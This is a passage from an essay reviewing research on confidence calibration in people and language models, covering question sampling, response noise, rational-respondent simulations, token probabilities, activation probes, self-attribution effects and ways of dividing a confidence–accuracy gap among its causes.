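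According to their theory, people who don't know an answer look for a clue and use the clue's usual reliability as their confidence. For example, a West German asked which of two cities was larger might remember that only one of them had a football team in the top division. The city with the team was larger in 91% of all pairs of large cities that differed in this way. Someone who had learned this from experience would be about 91% confident and well calibrated on a random sample of pairs. The same person would look badly overconfident on a quiz full of exceptions.

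To test the theory, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 ordinary quiz questions from an earlier study. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 new students and a new sample of cities.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
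|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions, first experiment | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 points |
| Random city pairs, first experiment | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Quiz questions, second experiment | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 points |
| Random city pairs, second experiment | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 points |

Sampling didn't make the whole calibration curve perfect. In the first experiment, when students said they were certain about a city pair, they were right 90.8% of the time, much better than the 72.4% they managed on the quiz but still short of 100%.

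The students' estimates of their total scores make it harder to attribute the entire gap to the quiz. After every 50 questions, they guessed how many they had got right. On the quiz, they expected about 25 right answers, only about one too few, although their ratings for individual answers added up to 33. So they seem to have known that quizzes are tricky and left this out of the rating for each answer. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that people compare a single question with other facts about cities, and a whole test with other tests. Even so, the students evidently had the information they needed to lower their ratings.

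On the random city pairs, the same students underestimated their scores by about nine answers out of 50. We would expect this from people who assumed they were taking another tricky quiz.

In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the city questions were also much easier, with 72% answered correctly compared with 53% on the quiz. The hard–easy effect could therefore explain the difference even if sampling played no part. When they asked people to compare American states, accuracy ranged from 49% to 68% depending on the topic, and people were again overconfident.

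Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) replied in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* with a review of two-option general-knowledge tests. They counted a test as sampled only if the researchers had defined a population, such as all the world's countries, and drawn from it at random.

| | Selected questions | Sampled questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of data sets | 95 | 35 |
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
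| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Gap | +9 points | +1 point |
| Gap on hard tests, matched for accuracy | +10 points | +5 points |

People were equally confident on both kinds of test, so the difference in the gap came from accuracy. The last row is the most direct reply to Griffin and Tversky. Selected and sampled tests there had the same accuracy, 65% on average, but the selected ones still produced twice as much overconfidence, so difficulty can't explain the difference. The remaining 5 points on hard sampled tests might be genuine overconfidence, but noise at the ends of the scale would account for about two of them, and picking out sampled tests with low scores also picks out tests with scores that were low by chance.

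Juslin and colleagues also point out that very hard tests are flawed evidence of overconfidence. If accuracy is 50% and the confidence scale starts at 50, mean confidence can't fall below accuracy, and any variation in the ratings puts it above. They found no sampled test with accuracy above 75% that showed significant overconfidence.

### What remains after the corrections

Juslin and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the hard–easy effect is real, using 17 sampled data sets from their own laboratory. They corrected for noise at the ends of the scale by simulating respondents with correct beliefs and noisy reports. To remove the effect of luck, they split each data set's questions in two, measured difficulty on one half and the confidence gap on the other, then swapped the halves.

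| Correction | Change in the gap when accuracy rises by 10 points | Share of the variation in gaps that accuracy explains |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.3 points | 51% |
| Ends of the scale | −4.1 points | 31% |
| Split questions | −4.2 points | 23% |
| Both | −2.0 points | 6% |

After both corrections, the fitted line predicts 3 points of overconfidence at an accuracy of 50% and 6 points of underconfidence at 100%. The slope no longer differs significantly from zero. But with so few data sets, it could be anywhere from about −4.7 to +0.7 points, so a substantial effect remains possible.

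The correction for noise also assumes part of what it is meant to show. The size of the noise was chosen so that simulated respondents with correct beliefs matched the real calibration curve. If people's beliefs were too extreme, the estimate would include this as extra noise, and the correction would then remove it. An estimate from repeated answers to the same questions would avoid this problem.

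The split-question method came from Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*. In three experiments, they separated systematic errors in confidence from the statistical effects that appear whenever judgments are imperfect. With questions on eight topics, the hard–easy effect was no longer significant once they measured difficulty on separate questions. People still tended to be overconfident overall, slightly on two-option questions and markedly when giving ranges, and the amount varied with the topic.

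*On the importance of random error in the study of probability judgment*, by Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), is a more direct challenge to the idea that noise explains everything, particularly since two of its authors had helped develop that idea. They devised a method to estimate how much apparent overconfidence random error would produce in a perfectly calibrated person, applied it to a new study, and found clearly more overconfidence than that. Juslin and colleagues list this among the studies that used difficult questions, so the selection of questions might explain the excess.

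These studies suggest that people have little general overconfidence on two-option questions about familiar subjects. The evidence for this is much weaker on other kinds of question. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the extra overconfidence when people give ranges to how noise interacts with the format, but they also found a modest bias specific to ranges.

### Dorst's argument about rational respondents

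A sensible person can do badly on a calibration test even when the confidence reports contain no noise and the questions weren't chosen for their surprising answers. Dorst (2023) uses this in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* to question the step from "people are miscalibrated" to "people are irrationally overconfident".

He imagines Bianca, who can read from the markings on a coin how likely it is to land heads. To test her, we show her many coins that have already been tossed, and she says how confident she is that each one landed heads. If she is 80% confident about a group of coins and about 80% of them landed heads, we have evidence that she can read them. The inference works because, if we knew each coin's true bias, we would match our confidence to it, and learning how one coin landed would not change our confidence about the others. A calibration test needs the same two assumptions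 about the confidence that a respondent's evidence supports.

Then we look at her total score, which she didn't know when she gave her ratings. A low score can mean that many of the coins were close to fair, which Bianca could see, or that unusually many landed tails, which she couldn't. Usually it means some of both. Dorst simulated 100,000 tests in which Bianca read every coin perfectly, and grouped them by score:

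| Share that landed heads | Bianca's mean confidence | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.7% | +12.7 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| 90% | 77% | −13 points |

This is the hard–easy effect in someone who makes no mistakes, and it can reverse the meaning of a result. Suppose a person gives 50 answers at 80% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and we initially think there is a 37.5% chance that their evidence supports an average confidence below 75%. Normally the result should raise that chance to 78%. But if the low total score leads us to expect accuracy to be 10 percentage points below confidence even for rational answers, the same result should lower it to 22%.

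Dorst therefore proposes comparing the real calibration curve with the curves of simulated rational respondents instead of with the diagonal. The evaluator simulates these respondents taking the same kind of test and keeps only the simulated tests whose total score matches the real one.

He tried this with 200 Americans, who each compared 20 random pairs of the country's 20 largest cities. On questions that fewer than 75% of people got right, mean confidence was 75.1% and accuracy was 45.2%. On the easier questions, mean confidence was 84.7% and accuracy was 92.1%. The simulated curves for perfectly rational respondents were also far from the diagonal, but the real curves were flatter, so people did worse than perfectly rational respondents would. Adding a large amount of random error to the simulated ratings brought the simulated curves close to the real ones.

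Dorst acknowledges a problem with that model. Only 183 of 8 million simulated tests scored 51.5% or lower, while real people scored 45.2% on the hard questions. He then built a second model in which a person's evidence about a whole subject can be misleading, so many answers go wrong together. It fitted well with half as much random error, but he chose it after seeing the data and says readers should discount it for that reason.

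The best reply is that bad luck should even out. Across all the questions in this study, including the easy ones, mean confidence was 79.8% and accuracy was 68.0%. With thousands of answers to randomly chosen pairs, luck on individual questions can't produce a gap of almost 12 points. This reply doesn't rule out the second model, in which the gap arises because people's evidence about American cities misled them. But people who know that their evidence sometimes misleads them should be less confident, and their average gap over many subjects should be close to zero. If the gap stays positive on subjects that the evaluator chose in advance, misleading evidence is no longer a good explanation.

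By this standard, the results on two-option questions favor Dorst's side, since the 35 sampled data sets in the review had an average gap of only 1 point. Three years before that review, Harvey had reviewed the debate and concluded that some overconfidence remains under representative sampling.

Another, simpler explanation for the 12-point gap in Dorst's study may be that people misread the question. He asked about the population of the city proper, and by that measure San Jose is larger than Seattle. Anyone who thought of the whole metropolitan area would confidently choose Seattle.

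Dorst suggests that his argument may extend to ranges. A 90% range is right only if both its lower and upper limits are, and a respondent should be 95% sure of each. If only 75% of such beliefs turn out true on a hard test, a rational person's 90% ranges would miss at least 44% of the time. But this assumes that the test is hard, and doesn't explain why ranges would be too narrow across many subjects.

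A belief can also be rational without being well calibrated. In one of Dorst's examples, Georgie is wrong about geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook. She isn't irrational, but her beliefs are miscalibrated, and anyone who relies on her confidence will be misled. An evaluator who wants to measure genuine miscalibration should therefore remove the effect of luck from the gap between confidence and accuracy but leave in the effect of misleading evidence, as long as the questions fairly represent the subject.

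### Using the corrections on people and models

*Repeated measurement* estimates the noise without assuming anything about calibration. If the respondent in the opening example rated every answer twice, the two ratings would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of the questions. The evaluator can infer a slip rate of 25% from that disagreement and predict that a respondent with correct beliefs would be right on 82.5% of the answers reported at 90%. If 75% of those answers are actually right, noise explains half of the 15-point gap between reported confidence and accuracy.

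People may remember their first rating and repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. Repeating a question also can't show whether a rating changed because the respondent's belief wavered or because they reported it carelessly, and it misses any error that a respondent makes the same way every time.

Language models don't remember earlier sessions, so they suit this method well. Researchers already repeat questions to see how often a model's answers match, but to estimate response noise, the evaluator has to keep the answer fixed and ask only for the rating again. Varying the wording slightly helps, because a model set to always choose its most probable output will otherwise repeat the same number and appear to have no noise. Noise may be a minor problem for models that rate nearly every answer 90, 95 or 100, since that tendency is consistent rather than random.

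Split samples stop the same lucky or unlucky answers from counting towards both difficulty and overconfidence. With models, the evaluator can go further and measure difficulty by how well other models do, although models that share a misconception will also share some of the unlucky answers. Machine-learning researchers routinely split their questions too, but they do it to fit a correction on one part and test it on the other, as Moon did with models' judgments of their own answers. This kind of split doesn't remove the false hard–easy effect if the evaluator then sorts the test questions by the model's own score. LifeEval avoids the problem because its measure of difficulty comes from life tables.

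*Simulated calibrated respondents* show how perfect calibration would look on a particular test. The simplest version treats every stated confidence as the true probability of being right, so an answer rated 80% is randomly marked right with a probability of 80%. The evaluator repeats the simulation thousands of times, applying the same exclusions, groups and scores as for the real data.

This is especially useful for ECE, which chance can only push above zero. If a perfectly calibrated respondent gives 20 answers at each of five confidence levels (55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%), the average ECE is about 0.07. With 400 answers at each level, it falls to about 0.016. An ECE of 0.08 is therefore strong evidence of miscalibration on 2,000 answers but almost none on 100. The method works the same way for models and needs only the ratings the evaluator already has. To allow for response noise as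 well, the evaluator can add slips at the rate estimated from repeated ratings.

*Random sampling of questions* has to happen before the evaluation. The evaluator defines a population, such as all pairs of large cities or all the questions users asked in a month, and draws from it without looking at the answers. The PaLM experiment on ambiguous questions came fairly close to this because it used real Google searches.

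Humanity's Last Exam is at the opposite extreme, because its makers kept questions that leading models had failed. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 600 submitted questions at 90% confidence and 400 at 50% would get 60 of the first group and 200 of the second wrong. If the exam kept only those 260 questions and the model repeated its answers, its mean confidence would be 59% and its accuracy zero, a 59-point gap caused entirely by the choice of questions.

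The effect should be weaker for newer models that weren't used in the filtering, but they will make some of the same mistakes as the older models. A high calibration error on the exam does show that a model is overconfident on many questions it can't answer. To measure the model's calibration on expert questions in general, an evaluator would need a random sample of the submissions taken before filtering.

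Random sampling also has the drawback of making people look good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, because it selects mostly questions that most people get right. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports 16 experiments with two-option questions from several fields. People were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong on questions that most people got right, but this pattern consistently reversed on questions that most people got wrong. An evaluator who wants to know whether confidence gives any warning of a common misconception has to deliberately include questions that most people get wrong, and should report those results separately from the overall confidence gap.

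## Comparing stated confidence with other signs of belief

After an evaluator allows for noise and the choice of questions, there may still be a gap between stated confidence and accuracy. This gap could come from the respondent's beliefs or from how they report them. A comparison measure, a second sign of the same belief, can help separate the two. Suppose someone gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right. If they bet on those answers as if each had a 70% chance of being right, they probably believe 70% and exaggerate when they write a number. If they bet as if the chance were 90%, their belief itself is probably overconfident.

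This reasoning fails if the second measure reflects something other than the belief behind the stated number. It also fails if the evaluator has adjusted the second measure to fit known answers, because that measure will then look well calibrated whatever the respondent believes.

### Bets and repeated judgments from people

A good bet lets the person choose whether to win a prize, say $10, if their answer is right or if a draw from an urn succeeds. The evaluator varies the urn's chance of success. Someone who prefers their answer to a 65% draw, but prefers a 75% draw to their answer, is about 70% sure. (The bets in the 1977 experiments tested only one threshold, at about 98%.) Because the prize is the same either way, a dislike of risk shouldn't affect the choice. It would affect how much the person would pay for a ticket worth $10 if their answer is right. An offer of $6 could come from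 someone who is 60% sure or from a cautious person who is 80% sure.

Some people enjoy betting on their own knowledge, while others prefer known odds to odds they have to estimate. Either preference changes the point at which they switch between bets. Betting can also make people reconsider, in which case the bet measures a newer belief than the one they reported. To check for this, the evaluator can have half the people bet before they state their confidence.

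An evaluator can test stated confidence without using money by asking the same questions again some weeks later, when people have forgotten their answers. If someone changes their answer on 10% of the questions, at most one answer in each conflicting pair can be right, so their accuracy over both sessions can't exceed 95%. If they wrote 99% every time, they were overconfident by at least 4 points. The evaluator doesn't need an answer key to work this out. The 95% limit may not hold if the person read a question differently the second time and answered both versions correctly.

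Consistent answers prove much less, since people can repeat the same mistake.

### Token probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can use the probability that a language model assigns to the letter of its chosen option as the model's confidence. On other questions, the evaluator can show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the word "true". Evaluators can't see these probabilities for many commercial models.

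Token probabilities apply to words, so using them to measure a model's belief in a claim requires deciding which words to count. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" Suppose a model gives 45% to "Yes", 15% to other words of agreement such as "Sure", 20% to "No" and 20% to words that don't answer the question. Its confidence is 45% if we count only "Yes", 60% if we count every word of agreement, and 75% if we also leave out the irrelevant words and rescale the rest. Keeling and Street reject even the last method, because a reply can express an attitude to a claim without affirming or denying it, as "maybe" seems to.

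Training also changes token probabilities. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a *base model*, and then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the two versions of six models on multiple-choice questions. These are the results for four of them:

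| Model | Calibration error (ECE), base model | Calibration error (ECE), chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 |

Accuracy rose slightly in every case. The later training may have raised both a chat model's token probabilities and its stated confidence, so finding both too high is only weak evidence of an overconfident belief.

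Researchers often correct token probabilities by *temperature scaling*, which divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant chosen to fit questions with known answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used a constant of 4.1 for GPT-4o, which is large enough to turn a split of 99% to 1% between two options into about 75% to 25%. The corrected probabilities had an ECE of only 0.046, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o held calibrated beliefs and misreported them. A correction fitted to known answers also made the stated confidence in the same paper look well calibrated, so a fair comparison should correct both measures or neither.

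### Agreement across repeated answers

The evaluator measures agreement by counting how often a model's most common answer appears over, say, 20 separate sessions, after grouping answers that mean the same thing. The count depends on the model's settings. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most probable next word, so it gives the same answer every time. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no words excluded, which reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. They say that even then, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reveal a belief.

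Agreement among repeated answers to the same question is better understood as an upper limit on accuracy than as an estimate of it. If the most common answer appears 80% of the time, an answer picked at random has at most an 80% chance of being right, or at most 20% if the most common answer is wrong.

Confident mistakes may be just as stable as confident right answers. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) took 40 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4.1 mini had confidently answered correctly and 40 that it had confidently got wrong, and ran them through three smaller models while slightly changing the input. The models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, changed by about the same amount on both sets. But the questions were sorted by GPT-4.1 mini's answers, and the smaller models may have got different ones wrong.

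Some published agreement scores depend on the answer key. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) reports a near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 for the "self-consistency" of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, but counted how many of ten answers were right rather than how many agreed. On another 2,000 questions, the model got all ten answers wrong 36.5% of the time. If it gave the same wrong answer ten times, Cacioli's count would put its confidence at zero instead of the 100% that agreement would give.

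### Classifiers trained on a model's activations

To build this measure, researchers record a model's activations on many questions and note which answers were right. They then fit a formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts correctness from the activations, and test it on new questions.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used this method on three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's accuracy on every question by having it answer 50 times. They then trained the classifier to predict that accuracy from activations recorded before the model began to answer, and trained a second classifier to predict the model's stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifiers explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions.

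The classifier that predicted accuracy and the one that predicted stated confidence used almost unrelated patterns of activation. The cosine similarity between their weights stayed below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Removing the patterns that predicted accuracy barely affected the prediction of stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar then adjusted the activations while each model was stating its confidence, by whatever amount would bring the stated number close to the accuracy classifier's prediction. On a set of mathematics problems, this greatly reduced the calibration error (ECE, in percentage points):

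| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5 | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 36.0 | 10.7 |

They conclude that poor calibration in stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". On this view, the models have the information they need but fail to express it in the number they give. The table also shows that how well calibrated stated confidence appears depends heavily on the measure it is compared with. It looks better calibrated than token probabilities, probably because a model that has written out its working is almost certain to write the answer that working leads to, even if the working is wrong.

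I don't think the classifier shows that the models believed one thing and reported another. Suppose a model gets 80% of algebra problems right and 30% of geometry problems. Its activations have to distinguish the two subjects, or it couldn't attempt either. A classifier trained on those activations will learn from the answer key to predict 30% whenever it detects geometry, even if the model has no view about how good it is at geometry.

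The improvement after the adjustment has the same weakness. Miao and Ungar fitted the classifier's predictions to questions with known answers, so we should expect those predictions to be well calibrated. The adjustment then made the models write numbers close to them. This shows that Miao and Ungar could control the stated number, but not that a model reporting honestly would have chosen the better number.

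Miao and Ungar also found that the directions for confidence and accuracy in the model's activations became opposed when a prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. The similarity between them was as low as −0.63, compared with up to +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating. They attribute this to reasoning that interferes with the rating. But their prompt asks for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so it had not yet reasoned in words.

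Changing a model's activations and observing its output gives better evidence about which information it uses. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They took activations from a question on which the model had stated low confidence and inserted them at the line break right after an answer it had rated with high confidence. The stated confidence in that answer fell, although the question and answer were the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had much less effect, so the model must use something stored at the line break when it rates its answer.

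One position later, a classifier could still predict both correctness and stated confidence, but changing the activations there had no effect. A classifier can therefore make accurate predictions from information that the model doesn't use, at least at that position.

Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, compared with 38% for the activations at the line break. Token probabilities and stated confidence were both informative, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71 respectively. The model seems to assess its answer separately after writing it. If so, token probabilities and stated confidence may be different assessments, and a difference between them needn't be a reporting error.

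*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether such signals affect decisions. Pushing the same model's activations from low towards high confidence reduced the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. But the researchers had found the high-confidence direction by comparing the model's preference for its best answer with its preference for declining, so some of the effect may come from making the model less inclined to decline rather than more confident.

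Training can make a model's stated confidence more informative. When Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of its ten answers had been right, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.55 to 0.77 on new questions. Training on the same numbers in random order gave 0.50. An earlier run, planned in advance, failed because it left out the questions the model usually got wrong, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence. But the successful training relied on the answer key, so it may have taught the model where it tends to fail rather than how to report what it already believed.

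A classifier would measure a model's belief better if researchers trained it to predict the model's decisions, such as whether to decline to answer or double-check an answer, and used the answer key only to test the classifier's calibration.

### Confidence in one's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with an answer already filled in, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The differences, in percentage points, were:

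| How the model gave its confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | +15.8 | +7.6 |
| Percentage | +18.1 | +11.2 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 | +22.2 |

The headline finding that models are up to 26% more confident in their own answers uses the largest of the three averages. For Qwen3 30B, the difference with phrases was 46 points.

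The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's reply, whether or not the model had chosen it, so exactly a quarter of the answers were right. The ratings for the four options should therefore add up to 100%. On average, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user, depending on how the model gave its confidence.

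This could be a reporting effect. The answer is the same in both cases, and a model may rate its own reply highly because people in conversation usually stand by what they have just said. The wording of the prompts also differed slightly. When asking for a percentage, the prompt said "your answer" if the answer was presented as the model's own and "the answer" otherwise.

But the model could also have changed its belief for a sensible reason. A model that normally gets 75% of such questions right should be more confident in an option it chose than in one picked at random. If the conversation shows that it chose C, that is evidence for C. This inference is misleading in the experiment, which attributes answers to the model that it would never have given. The totals above 100% are also harder to interpret, because the model saw different evidence in each of the four conversations. The effect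 also appeared on open-ended questions with no listed options, where it averaged 7 to 20 points.

The evidence tends to suggest that the change goes beyond how models use the confidence scale. The probability of the word "true" also rose, and that measure doesn't require a model to interpret percentages. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models that could see their first answer became more confident in it and were less likely to change it after contrary advice, so the effect extends to decisions as well as ratings.

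Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it, because this improved calibration in most of their tests. This may produce a more useful rating, but better calibration doesn't establish which rating reflects the model's belief. A model may also doubt an answer because it came from a user, or agree with it to be polite. A third version that attributes the answer to no one would help show which attribution, to the model or to the user, shifts the rating.

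### When almost every rating is the maximum

Comparison measures help little if the stated confidence never changes. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, the models gave 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, although their accuracy ranged from only about 59% to 76%. Two of the models never gave a rating below 50.

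A model that writes 95 next to every answer may be sure of them all, or it may treat 95 as the usual way to end a reply. The evaluator can calculate the confidence gap, but the ratings vary too little to help explain it. The lack of variation also makes a weak correlation with another measure uninformative, so the finding that token probabilities explained almost none of the variation in these ratings is little help in deciding between the two explanations.

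When Cacioli replaced the percentages with ten phrases, accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models. The instructions were to rate "the answer above", but the models had not answered yet. As a result, many probably gave a rating and never answered the question.

A model's confidence ratings can be informative even when most are high, if the few lower ones fall mainly on wrong answers. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) examined 33 models on up to 1,500 questions each. The typical model gave a rating of 90 or more on 91% of the questions, but the average AUROC was 0.70. By contrast, Gemma 3 1B gave exactly 100 on 96% of the questions, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The paper also withdraws the evidence for a screening test that had classed seven small models' ratings as invalid, so the raw counts are safer to rely on.

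### Whether there is a single belief to measure

So far, we have assumed that each respondent has one degree of belief, which every measure reflects more or less accurately. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have such beliefs but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that the usual measures could be wrong even if the beliefs exist. People may also lack such beliefs. In the survey about human extinction, for example, many respondents may have had no estimate until someone asked.

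Some models' responses are hard to explain by a single belief. In another test that Cacioli analysed, 20 models answered 452 two-option questions, then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, and on 37% of them it both withdrew the answer and bet on it. Yet its percentage ratings on other questions separated right answers from wrong ones better than most models' did. Across the 20 models, those with the most informative decisions to withdraw didn't tend to have the most informative ratings.

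The contradiction could have less drastic explanations. R1 may have misunderstood what withdrawing an answer meant, and the ratings came from different questions. Scoring errors can also create such contradictions. An earlier version of the analysis made R1's confidence look inverted because the program had recorded 71 refusals as confident wrong answers.

Noise alone can make two measures of one belief disagree. If $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the correlations of each measure with a repeat of itself, and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two measures, then the correlation without noise would be about

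$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}}$$

Suppose someone's confidence ratings correlate at 0.6 with their bets. If repeated ratings correlate at 0.7 and repeated bets at 0.6, the correlation corrected for noise is 0.93, and both measures could easily reflect a single belief. If both repeats correlate at 0.95, the corrected correlation is only 0.63, and the two measures must reflect at least partly different things. This correction assumes that the noise in the two measures is unrelated. Even a high correlation doesn't show which measure has the right level, since one could be consistently 20 points above the other.

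Even if a model has no single belief, an evaluator can still measure how well each signal is calibrated when obtained in a particular way. The model's stated percentages might be 20 points above its accuracy on a set of questions, for example, but the evaluator couldn't call that gap genuine miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that evaluators always state which signal they tested, since users see only the model's words while other software may rely on its token probabilities.

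The evaluator can also check whether the answers are consistent, for example whether the probabilities of competing options add up to 100%. Another test is how well a signal works for a particular decision. If a hospital plans to have a doctor review every answer that a model rates below 90%, the evaluator can count how many wrong answers would go unreviewed and how many right ones the doctor would have to read.

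## Dividing a measured gap among its causes

An evaluator who has run several of these checks can combine them by correcting one fault at a time and recalculating the gap after each one.

Suppose 50 people each answer the same 20 questions, which makes 1,000 answers. Mean confidence is 85% and the grader marks 700 answers right, so the gap is 15 points. Regrading finds 30 right answers that the grader had marked wrong. Accuracy rises to 73% and the gap falls to 12. Interviews then show that everyone understood one of the questions in a way the evaluator hadn't meant. Those 50 answers had a mean confidence of 90%, and only five were right. Without them, the gap is

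$$\frac{850-45}{950}-\frac{730-5}{950} = 84.7\% - 76.3\% = 8.4 \text{ points}$$

Grading errors therefore account for 3.0 points and misreading for 3.6, and 8.4 points remain.

### Why the order of the corrections matters

The evaluator could just as well have removed the misread question first. If none of the regraded answers belonged to that question, the shares come out slightly differently:

| | Grading corrected first | Misreading corrected first | Average |
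|---|---|---|---|
| Grading errors | 3.00 | 3.16 | 3.08 |
| Misreading | 3.58 | 3.42 | 3.50 |
| Remainder | 8.42 | 8.42 | 8.42 |

The 30 regraded answers are 3.0% of 1,000 answers but 3.2% of 950. Overlap between the grading errors and the misreading matters more than this difference. If the five right answers to the misread question had been among the 30, removing that question first would have left only 25 answers to regrade. Grading would then account for 2.6 points of the gap and misreading for 3.9.

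Banks have the same problem when they explain why a new loss forecast differs from the last one. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that the shares add up exactly to the total difference whatever order the inputs are changed in, but each input's share can vary a lot with the order. According to *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023), there is no theoretical reason to prefer one order.

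The usual solution is to average each cause's contribution over all possible orders. The result is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method splits the joint effect of two inputs equally between them. In the example, the joint effect is the 0.16 points that shift from one cause to the other when the order changes.

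With three causes, the evaluator can make the corrections in six orders and has to calculate the gap for all eight combinations of corrections. A cause's share is a weighted average of how much its correction lowers the gap. The weights are one third when the correction comes first, one third when it comes last, and one sixth for each of the two cases where it comes second, after one of the other corrections.

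*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) objects that an average can hide a cause's effect when its share is positive in one order and negative in the other. Suppose the grader marked 20 right answers wrong, all on the misread question, and 10 wrong answers right elsewhere. Correcting the grading first lowers the gap by 1.0 point, while correcting it after removing the misread question raises the gap by 1.05. The average is almost zero, although the grader made 30 mistakes.

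Averaging across orders sets the shares by convention, so they are not findings about the respondents. The remainder, which is usually what the evaluator cares about, is the same in every order.

If the evaluator knows which question people answered instead, rescoring their answers is better than removing them. Suppose 40 of the 50 answers were right for the question people had in mind. The total is then 765 right out of 1,000, and the gap is 8.5 points. As long as no answer needs both corrections, misreading accounts for 3.5 points whichever correction is made first, because the number of answers stays the same.

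### Published attempts to divide a gap

No published study seems to have divided a confidence gap among grading errors, misreading and belief in this way. *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior When Betting on Oneself* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Gutierrez, 2024) comes closest, separating people's beliefs about their own test scores from their taste for betting on themselves.

The researchers first find the score at which a student is equally happy to bet on doing worse or on doing better. Both bets are on the student's own performance, so a taste for such bets doesn't affect the choice between them, and the student must consider the two results equally likely. The researchers then find the lottery, with a known chance of winning, that the student considers exactly as attractive as a bet on reaching that score. In an example from *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* (2022), a draft of the paper,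 a student's choices in the first step implied a 50% chance of getting at least 40% of the questions right. The matching lottery had a 62% chance of winning, so the student's taste for the bet added 12 percentage points.

For any such bet, the draft splits the difference exactly:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{matching chance} - \text{true chance} ={}& (\text{belief} - \text{true chance}) \\
&+ (\text{matching chance} - \text{belief})
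\end{aligned}
$$

In the first experiment, with 58 students, the two parts had opposite signs. The students' beliefs were underconfident, but they liked betting on themselves, so their bets looked neither over- nor underconfident. An evaluator who had only the bets would have reported good calibration. The split assumes that the students understood the bets. The interviews also took 75 minutes on average, so few evaluators would have time to copy the method.

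Some studies of language models collect part of the data needed to divide a calibration gap among its causes. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) classified models' wrong answers to questions about Wikipedia tables. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 174 of 774 wrong answers were "format mismatches". If the model answered 2,000 questions, as GPT-4o did, and all 174 were right answers in the wrong form, regrading them would raise accuracy by 8.7 points. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 23.5 points, so format mismatches could account for more than a third of it. The paper doesn't use the count to adjust its calibration figures.

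*Beyond Calibration* (2026) had two people sort 200 wrong answers into missing knowledge, invented knowledge and faulty reasoning. The two agreed closely, but they had no category for a misread question or a wrong answer key, so every error counted against the model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) breaks the gap down by type of question and finds that models tend to write 25% on unknowable questions even when they are right far more often than that. This shows where some of the miscalibration occurs but not why, since 25% could be what the models believe or the number they write when they are guessing.

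### Varying the wording and the scale together

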